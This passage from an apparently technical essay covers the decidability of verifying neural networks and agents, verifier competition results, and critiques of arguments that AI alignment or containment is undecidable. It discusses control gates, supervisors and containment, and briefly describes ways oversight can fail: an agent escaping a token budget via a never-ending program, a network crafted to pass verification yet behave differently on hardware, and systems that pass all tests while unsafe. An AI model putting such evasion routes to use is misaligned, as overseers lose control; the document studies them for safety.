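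The text can encode a possible solution by how often each token occurs. For x² − 2y² = 1, let x be the number of a's and y the number of b's. Three a's, two b's and one end marker make six tokens, with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An attention layer that weights all positions equally computes these shares. A second layer can multiply two shares. For example, if every a carries the share of b's and every other token carries 0, the average over the text is the share of a's times the share of b's. The transformer can then check that (1/2)² − 2 · (1/3)² = (1/6)², which holds because x = 3 and y = 2 solve the equation.

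Each text needs only finitely many bits of precision, but no fixed number is enough for all texts, because the shares shrink as the text gets longer. This undecidability result therefore does not apply to a transformer that uses 16-bit numbers.

| Attention and position information | Bits per value | Text length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, precise positions | Grow with the text | Any | Undecidable |
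| The same | Any computable precision | At most n tokens | NP-complete (n in unary) or NEXP-complete (n in binary) |
| Softmax or hard attention, repeating positions | Fixed | Any | In NEXP |
| Attention to one position, only backwards or forwards | Fixed | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax attention, no positions | Grow with the text | Any | Undecidable |

A deployed language model has a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, called its context window. Questions about one pass of such a model are therefore decidable, though answering them may take far too much computation.

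### When a language model runs in a loop

A language model produces one token per forward pass. The program that runs it adds the token to the text and starts another pass, so the model works much like the repeated network. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and its design doesn't fix how many. Published results seem to conflict on whether this makes a transformer Turing-complete.

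*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. The proof treats the window as a queue, in which each new token joins at one end while the oldest drops out at the other. A machine with a queue can simulate a Turing machine by storing the tape in the queue and cycling through it repeatedly. The transformer's weights never change, but its window has to be as long as the tape. Li and Wang prove that with a window of length s, such models can solve exactly the problems that can be solved using memory proportional to s.

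Other proofs let something else grow. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) describes models whose attention scores increase with the logarithm of the text's length. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid high precision, but the size of their model grows with the logarithm of the number of steps it has to simulate. If the model can replace its earlier text with a summary, its size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory required. The growth is slow, and they calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But they also point out that training may be unable to find suitable weights even if they exist.

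*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) objects that such proofs often describe a family of models, with a larger one for each longer input, whereas a company deploys one model with a context window of fixed size. What that model can compute depends on how the system handles text that no longer fits in the window. If a summary replaces the older text, only a fixed amount of information survives, so the system computes with constant memory. If the model instead reads from the front of a queue of text and adds each new token at the end, the available memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the model can call a tool that runs arbitrary programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of what the model itself does.

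*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing-complete, even with a chain of thought. Such a transformer cannot compute the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 correctly for every number of terms, because each added term changes the sum, but the position signals eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to 0.

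They then show that a simple agent is Turing-complete. An agent here is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools and stored notes. Each round simulates one step of a Turing machine, and the tape is stored in memory outside the model. The tools only fetch and replace pieces of text, so the Turing-completeness comes from the loop and the unlimited memory.

Their experiment suggests that such a loop also makes long calculations more reliable. On 1,300 arithmetic expressions, the model GLM4.5-air answered 73% correctly in a single response and 83% when it worked through each expression one operation at a time. With 30 operations per expression, the loop improved accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points across the three models tested. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra step can introduce an error. The models are small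 or no longer recent, and making fewer mistakes on 30 operations does not show that a model has unlimited computing power.

### What a limit on the agent changes

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again for an agent with unlimited time and memory. Suppose such an agent can run Python programs and reliably follows the instruction "run this program, and when it has finished, delete the file". It deletes the file if and only if the program stops, so no procedure can predict, for every prompt, whether the agent will delete the file. This holds even for a fixed model, because the programs come from the prompts.

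A token budget limits the number of forward passes, but not necessarily the agent's total computation. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens can use a few dozen of them to start a program that runs forever. To make questions about the agent decidable, the limit must also cover the running time of its tools and the amount of data they can store. A single run with a known prompt and known random choices is then easy to predict, because one can carry it out in a copy of the agent's environment. Determining whether any prompt leads to a forbidden action is still as hard as it is for the repeated network with a limit.

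As in bounded model checking, the answer covers only what happens within the limit. If an operator restarts the agent with the notes from its last run, the two runs form one longer computation, and the result for a single run does not apply to it.

In the table, the question is always whether any allowed input leads to a given behaviour.

| System | What is limited | Difficulty in the worst case |
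|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with ReLU neurons | Input size, number of operations | NP-complete |
| One pass of a language model | Text length, precision | Decidable; for expressive transformers, NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how one writes the length limit |
| Language model in a loop with a fixed window and no outside memory or tools | Memory, but not time | Decidable in principle, because the window's contents must eventually repeat |
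| Agent with limits on tokens, tool time and storage | Everything | Decidable; in NP or NEXP, depending on how one writes the limits |
| Agent with unlimited time and outside memory | Only the model itself | Undecidable |

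## Proving a property of one particular network

Worst-case hardness concerns all networks at once, but a user usually has one question about one network. A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to determine whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output.

To check that an image classifier is robust around a certain photo, for example, the user might choose as inputs all images in which every pixel is within 2/255 of its value in the photo, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The forbidden outputs are those that give a wrong class the highest score. Bournez and colleagues studied the same reachability question for many passes through the network instead of one.

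### Bounds, layer by layer

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
output = a + b
```

If x is positive, a equals x and b is 0. If x is negative, a is 0 and b equals −x. The output is therefore |x|, which is never more than 1. Suppose the user wants a proof that it is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, as the interval domain does for the variables of a program. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so a and b each lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This range includes values above 1.5, so the method does not prove the claim, although it is true. The range is too wide because the intervals do not record that a and b can never both be 1.

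With a linear relaxation, the verifier keeps track of how each unit depends on x. A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, b ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and the output is at most 1, which proves the claim.

For lower limits, the verifier can use any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1, since all of these lines lie on or below the graph of ReLU(x). With slope 1 for a and slope 0 for b, the output is at least x, which guarantees only that it is at least −1. With equal slopes, x cancels out again and the output is at least 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest verifiers, improves these slopes (the α in its name) step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

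### Splitting into cases

The verifier can also prove the claim with intervals alone if it splits the input region in two. If x lies in [0, 1], then b is 0 and a lies in [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], then a is 0 and b lies in [0, 1], so the output again lies in [0, 1]. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds, stops if they settle the question, and otherwise splits the region and repeats the process on each part.

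The number of cases can double with every split. Suppose a network has n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and outputs |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|, and the user claims that the output is at most n + ½. Intervals give an upper bound of 2 for each term, and splitting on the sign of an input lowers the bound for its term to 1. If even one term remains unsplit, the total bound is at least n + 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier therefore has to split on all n signs, which makes 2ⁿ cases, or more than a billion for n = 30. A linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 for each term without splitting, so it proves the claim in a single case.

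Linear relaxations have the same problem on other networks. For example, suppose a network has two inputs x and w, each between −1 and 1, and outputs |x + w| + |x − w|. The output is twice the larger of |x| and |w|, so it is at most 2. But x + w and x − w can each range from −2 to 2, so the relaxation bounds each term by 2 and the sum by 4. To prove that the output is at most 3, the verifier can split on the signs of x + w and x − w. In the four cases the output is 2x, 2w, −2w or −2x, none of which exceeds 2. If a network adds up 15 such pairs, each with its own inputs, proving this way that the total is at most 31 takes 2³⁰ cases.

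One way to avoid this is to add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several units, such as the fact that the two terms of a pair never add up to more than 2. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes. The β in its name stands for multipliers that help it use the conditions that define a case, such as x + w ≥ 0, when it computes bounds.

Most verifiers also look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. If the user had claimed that |x| is at most 0.9, trying x = 1 would have refuted the claim. With enough time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound always finds the right answer, because the network is a linear function once every unit is decided. Verifiers with this property are called complete, though in practice they may run out of time before finding the answer.

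### Results from 2026

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total, and the benchmarks' average time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The table shows some of the tools.

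| Tool | Questions answered correctly | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in VNN-COMP (2021). Vibecheck, which came second, is new. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The shares depend heavily on one benchmark of very small networks, which supplied 1,080 of the questions. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%.

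SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Some of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, most of the proofs seem to need more than one round of bounds.

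The number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights) is a poor guide to how hard these questions are:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT problems | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
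| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

The 3-SAT networks resemble the one in the NP-hardness proof, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems because they have at most 100 variables. Tools have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first verified them in 2017, the questions took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The time limit is now 116 seconds. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel.

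The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification feasible. Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and simple bounds don't capture this shared dependence. The benchmark also leaves out images that a basic method can verify, so 62% is not the share to expect on ordinary images.

### Transformers and the size of current models

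For larger transformers, the guarantees are weaker. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed input-to-output bounds for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They believe no one had reported such bounds for a model that size. Their method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around one input and adds a margin for the error. They estimate this margin by sampling and, for GPT-2, double it to be safe. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the bounds are not proven because the margin is estimated from samples.

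The input region was also tiny. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Zhang and colleagues let these numbers vary by 0.0005 to 0.002. They estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no text other than the original. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41% of the cases, although the search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might hold.

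Another approach is to change the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model of GPT-2's size and replaces one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties of the result for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, but does not claim to verify the original GPT-2.

Current language models are thousands of times larger. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition.

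### Rounding and undetected errors

Most verifiers model networks in real-number arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search method that uses this difference to find inputs for which complete verifiers give wrong answers.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the user's conditions by a tiny amount. The output of the example network is at most 1, but a tool could have submitted x = 1.000001 as a counterexample to this true claim, and the organisers might have accepted both that counterexample and another tool's proof. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly in the region. The output may still miss the forbidden set by up to 0.0001, but the organisers do not use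 such a borderline case to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Ladner and colleagues do not give the cause of most wrong answers, so it is unclear from their results how many came from rounding. Some had simpler causes. For example, a new tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

The count of wrong answers also misses some errors. The organisers don't know the right answer to most questions, so they mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the competition counted 204 of them as correct. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN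 could prove. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be right, but its perfect score is weak evidence of that. In the long run, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A correct proof about a network's mathematics may not hold for the network in use, because the order of additions can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 is 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) is 0, because rounding removes the 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and settings. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that an attacker could use this to build a network that behaves well in the verifier's calculation but differently on a particular machine. More precise arithmetic in the verifier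 does not help unless the deployed network uses it too.

### Training a network that is easy to verify

How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], replacing it with ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x) + ½ leaves its value unchanged but adds two undecided units. One of the competition's benchmarks uses this idea to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

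Certified training instead makes the network itself easier to verify. In each training step, the program computes bounds for a region around every training image and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong class, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained with both this penalty and one for misclassifying images altered by an attack. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network to verify them.

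| Images and allowed change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. So protection against changes of 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, reduces accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and protection against changes of 8/255 reduces it by almost 40.

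The wider network for 2/255 is more accurate, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer of its answers robust, which may be due to a limit of the verifier. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so the results don't show which network is more robust. Across the six networks tested, the 2,994 unfinished cases would have taken about 35 days to run one after another. More computing power could settle some of them.

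### Writing down what to prove

More computing power doesn't help if nobody can state the property to be proved. Some networks have properties that are easy to state. For example, ACAS Xu, which advises pilots how to avoid collisions, must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Distances, speeds and angles are inputs to the network, so engineers can write this rule as inequalities. Similarly, a network that estimates how many results a database search will return should never give a lower estimate for a broader search.

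Robustness is a substitute for the real goal of an image classifier. A car maker wants the classifier to recognise a stop sign whenever a careful driver would, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a stop sign. Researchers instead take a small region around a photo and assume that the right answer is the same throughout. One benchmark's regions cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

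A second network can also define the condition. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The condition is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions. But a proof shows only that the two networks agree, so the property can hold with the car at the wrong distance if both make the same mistake.

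The competition's benchmark most closely related to honesty is safeNLP. Part of it concerns questions such as "are you a robot?", which a chatbot should answer truthfully. The benchmark's designers collected many versions of each question, with spelling mistakes, changed words and paraphrases. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the input region is the smallest box that contains all of them. The property to prove is that a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box as a question of this kind. The rest of the benchmark does the same for requests for medical advice.

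Of the 1,080 properties, 418 hold and 662 fail. A failure may not matter, since most points in a box correspond to no sentence. A proof covers only the points in the box, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the small network's input. Even if the small network recognises the question every time, the chatbot may still claim to be human.

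For a whole language model, the input region is easy to state, since it can be every text up to a certain length. The output condition is harder, and nobody has a formal one for honesty or harmlessness. Honesty is, roughly, not asserting what one believes to be false, so a formal condition would have to specify which numbers inside the network represent its beliefs and when a piece of text asserts something. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asks and what they do with it, and neither is part of the network's calculation.

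One could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers and prove that the model never produces an answer that the classifier rejects. As with the road scenes, the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier wrongly accepts. Narrower goals can be stated exactly. For example, a company whose secret number is 4711 might find it useful to prove that a model never outputs that number, but the model could still reveal it by spelling it out in words.

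## Testing the claim that AI alignment is undecidable

AI alignment is the goal of making AI systems act as people intend. Several researchers use Rice's theorem or related results to argue that no procedure could determine whether a system is aligned, even with a precise definition of alignment, which nobody yet has.

Whether Rice's theorem applies depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that every output meets a condition that a program can check, alignment is a non-trivial semantic property. But if it means having the right aims, two systems with identical outputs might differ in alignment, so it is not a semantic property.

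Alignment is also not a semantic property if it depends on events outside the system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. This may be harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. The system still computes the same function, but people may no longer want it to help. Rice's theorem does not cover such definitions, and most published arguments use the first definition.

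### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds, and asks whether a control program could let the system act exactly when it will not harm people. To do this, the control program would have to determine whether running a given program on a given input will cause harm.

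Their proof is the same as the one for the secret number 4711, except that a harmful routine replaces the line that outputs the secret. A procedure that always predicted harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

This is a valid proof about all programs, but a superintelligence would be one program. To apply the proof to that one program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can describe any such machine, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that containing such a system is an incomputable problem.

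The conclusion does not follow from these assumptions. An interpreter modified to skip the harmful operation can still simulate every Turing machine, but it never harms anyone, so the right answer is "no harm" for every input. The question becomes undecidable if the system reliably does whatever its input asks, including harm, like the agent that deletes a file once a given program has finished.

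In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes the related objection that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, so we do not call them unpredictable in principle. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

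Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting the system. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. But a Turing-complete language and a rich input do not by themselves make a program impossible to verify. seL4 is written in C, and the flight-control programs that Astrée analyzed read sensors.

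A better defence of their view is that real systems have no single harmful operation to skip. Ordering a chemical may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the buyer does with it, so a control program would have to recognise harm in ordinary actions. The difficulty of defining and recognising harm is serious, but computability theory does not measure it.

The journal article is also more cautious than the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues). The article calls only "total containment" impossible, and it adds that approximate methods may achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. These errors need not be dangerous, because the theorem permits a sound control program, which would block some harmless systems but never allow a harmful one. Such a program might block too much to be useful.

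Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had classified. The proof of S(5) has since settled all of them, but the six-state machines remain open. People can therefore solve individual cases of an undecidable problem, though slightly larger cases can still be too hard.

### Who verifies the verifier

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for a broader limit. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. The central problem he identifies is that any verifier may contain errors, so it needs a verifier of its own, which needs another, and so on.

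This regress argument does not depend on Rice's theorem, and it applies even to a program that prints one word. It shows that verification cannot give absolute certainty, because people always have to trust something. But people can reduce what they have to trust, as they did by checking the proof of S(5) in Coq, so some guarantees are stronger than others.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove containment unsolvable "but only for arbitrary programs". He still calls powerful AI systems uncontainable because researchers consider attempts to confine them unlikely to succeed, which is a practical judgement rather than a theorem.

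*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* describes controlling deterministic systems as a much easier problem that is solvable in theory. But determinism alone does not make questions about a system decidable, since every program in the halting proof is deterministic.

In 2023, Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy published a survey of impossibility results about AI. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, they observe that many of these results rest on the same kind of self-referential construction. Results proved in similar ways tend to depend on the same conditions. A long list of them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a designer who avoids one condition, for example by accepting false alarms, may escape many of the results at once.

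### Building only systems that stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024 preprint; published in Scientific Reports in 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems and propose building only systems that always stop. They assume that people have already written a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output for a given input, and they call a system aligned if the judge approves all its outputs. If the system always stops and every input is L bits long, one can check its alignment by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and running the judge on each output.

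This works only because the inputs have a fixed length. For any program M and input w, we can write a system that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps, then gives a rejected answer if M has stopped and an approved answer otherwise. The system stops on every input, but it is aligned if and only if M runs forever on w. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that guaranteed stopping is enough to make other properties decidable.

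Their more practical proposal avoids the question. The judge checks each output before it leaves the system, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge approves. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3. A final step that lowers values above 1 to 1 and raises values below 0 to 0 guarantees a valid probability whatever the network does, and proving this doesn't require analyzing the network.

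The filter works only if the network and the judge both halt and every input has an approved answer. An agent runs the model in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues add a step counter that forces it to stop. Approving each output separately also doesn't ensure that a sequence of outputs is acceptable, because actions that are harmless alone might be harmful in combination.

Melo and colleagues also suggest building systems from parts already proved aligned. This works for properties that survive combination. If two parts always stop, so does a system that runs one after the other. But a limit on how much each part can change a number may not survive, since two parts that each change it by at most 1 can together change it by 2. Melo and colleagues accept that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

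### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting systems to finite machines only moves the problem. The reply relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and a record of who knows whom. A statement like "everyone knows someone" is true in some of these structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list exactly the statements of first-order logic, a standard language for such claims, that are true in every finite structure.

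The proof turns a run of a Turing machine into a structure. The objects represent moments in time and cells of the tape, and the relations record the machine's state, its head position and the symbol in each cell at each moment. For any machine M, one can write a statement that such a record begins correctly, follows M's rules and ends with M stopping. This statement is true in some finite structure if and only if M stops. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm that M runs forever for every M that does.

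A deployed system with limited memory and limited inputs is a single finite structure, so any statement of this kind about it can be decided by checking every combination of its objects. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this in a corollary, but argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad human-like abilities, would need a guarantee for every finite configuration because it might reach any of them by modifying itself.

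This argument also assumes that the configurations have no upper limit on size and that one procedure must handle every statement. If a company knows an upper limit on the hardware its system can use, there are finitely many configurations, so the question is decidable in principle. A designer also usually has only one design and one statement to prove about it. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a universal certifier, but the designer may still be able to prove that statement for all sizes at once, as people do when they prove that a sorting routine works for lists of any length.

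Gumbau Mezquita has a stronger reply about the single case. Chess on an ordinary board has finitely many positions, about 10⁴⁴, so the best move in each is decidable, but no computer could work through them all. Checking a fixed AI system might be similar, since some specifications are PSPACE-hard to check. The worst case may matter in practice here, because exhaustive checking is infeasible for large systems.

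But Gumbau Mezquita says that this hardness does not make every specification intractable. For example, one can quickly confirm a checkmate in two moves on the same chessboard. The argument also assumes, without proof, that a specification of alignment needs a logic expressive enough to cause the difficulty.

### Predicting changes and checking them

The self-modification result concerns an update rule, a program that takes the text of a system and returns the text of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes three things about it:

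- If two systems compute the same function, so do their successors.
- The rule makes at least one safe system unsafe.
- A system that never answers counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.

For any such rule, no procedure can determine, for every system, whether the update leaves the system's safety status unchanged. Under the first assumption, whether the status changes depends only on the function the system computes, so the question is semantic. The other two assumptions make the question non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies.

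Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that no procedure can tell whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next update, but an example from the same work shows that this does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a system stops on every input, and let the update make it loop forever on every input except 0. A system known to be safe then always becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is correct. The theorem's hard cases are systems whose present status is unknown.

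The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means that a system stops on input 0, and the update makes the system treat each input n as n + 1. A system known to be safe then stays safe after the update if and only if it originally stopped on input 1, and no procedure can determine that for every system.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample is a system whose version t answers every question with the t-th digit of π. The system never settles on one function, but one short proof shows that every version always answers with a single digit.

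Even when prediction is impossible, people can check each new version before it runs. An update rule by definition always finishes, so it produces the text of the next version while the current one is still in place. A gate can block the new version until an analyzer or a proof checker accepts it, as the Linux kernel does with eBPF programs.

| Policy | Does the result rule it out? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
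| Predict for every system whether an update will preserve its safety status | Yes, for rules that meet the three assumptions | None, since nobody can adopt the policy in full |
| Allow only kinds of change that provably preserve safety | No | Other improvements are lost |
| Check each version before it runs | No, if the check may reject safe versions | The system has to wait |
| Adopt only versions that come with a proof | No | Some safe versions have no proof that anyone can find |
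| Run each version while the check continues | No | An unsafe version can act in the meantime |

Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem "simply does not apply" to suitably restricted changes. A sound proof checker accepts only versions that have the property, so if the first version is also safe, all versions are. This answers the objection to requiring proofs, which is that checking each version again has no general guarantee of correctness. But no one can guarantee that a safe improvement will pass, so the system may stop improving.

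This guarantee requires that no version can bypass the gate. Replacing the proof checker is also a problem, because a system may be unable to prove that an equally strong new checker is trustworthy. By a relative of Gödel's second theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The simplest solution is to keep the checker outside the part that the system is allowed to change.

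Gumbau Mezquita also extends Yampolskiy's regress to AI systems that supervise each other, arguing that a weaker supervisor observes only a limited part of a system's behaviour, while an equally general one needs its own supervisor. This applies to a supervisor that relies on tests, but a proof checker does not have to observe any runs. A small fixed program can check the proof that a loop counter stays in [0, 100], and that proof covers every round of the loop.

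The warning is correct for tests. If version t of a system answers correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on all others, and its tests cover only inputs 0 to t, then every version scores 100% but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that this would happen by accident, but the example shows that a perfect record on known tests does not prove that a system is safe.

Gates that estimate safety have a related weakness because the risk accumulates across changes. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 is unsafe. To keep the total risk low over an endless series of changes, the gate has to become ever stricter. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that, under certain conditions, a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe cannot limit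 the total risk and still allow endless useful changes.

### Testing a system and reading it

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time. For Turing-complete systems, the argument uses Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so for them the relevant result is the NP-hardness of verifying neural networks.

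Agarwal adds an argument that is meant to hold even if NP-complete problems are easy. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it did not try. The example is a classifier with one parameter θ, which outputs 0 for inputs from 0 to θ and 1 for inputs between θ and 1. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests that avoid the inputs between 0.04 and 0.06 give the same results for θ = 0.04, which is aligned, and θ = 0.06, which is not.

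Anyone who can read θ can tell them apart immediately, so the argument applies to someone who can only send inputs to a system, such as an outside customer, but not to a developer who has its weights. In a large network, the answer is not obvious even from the weights, but the developer's obstacle is then the amount of computation rather than missing information, and Agarwal's first argument already covers that.

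Agarwal also shows that any two of the three guarantees are compatible. For example, a verifier can be both sound and fast if it computes bounds and declines to certify a system when those bounds are too loose. Verifying alignment therefore involves the same choice that designers of analyzers face.

Großmann cites Agarwal's results and others in claiming that reliable certification is generally infeasible in open-ended use. Großmann grants that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or alignment property hard to verify. They count against a general verification procedure, but the broader claim needs other support. For that, Großmann offers two arguments that do not depend on undecidability: human values are vague and unstable, and individually aligned systems could cause harm together.

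Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that no program can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. But their theorem concerns whether an arbitrary program will ever cause harm over its whole run. In their model, recognising the harmful action itself is easy.

### General agents and the designs engineers choose

Critics of verification can point out that general agents are not an easy class of programs to verify. seL4's developers wrote every line and could choose code that was easier to verify. Developers of neural networks choose the design and the training, but training sets the weights, so they do not choose the function directly. An agent built on such a network may also run code for tasks that nobody foresaw, on inputs that an attacker selected, and its developers will update it repeatedly. A proof about an earlier version on approved inputs therefore covers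 little of what the agent may do.

Defenders can answer that engineers still decide which tools an agent can use, how long its programs may run and which actions need approval, and that engineers can prove properties of these limits without understanding the network. Engineers also do not have to verify every possible system, because they can refuse to run any system they cannot verify.

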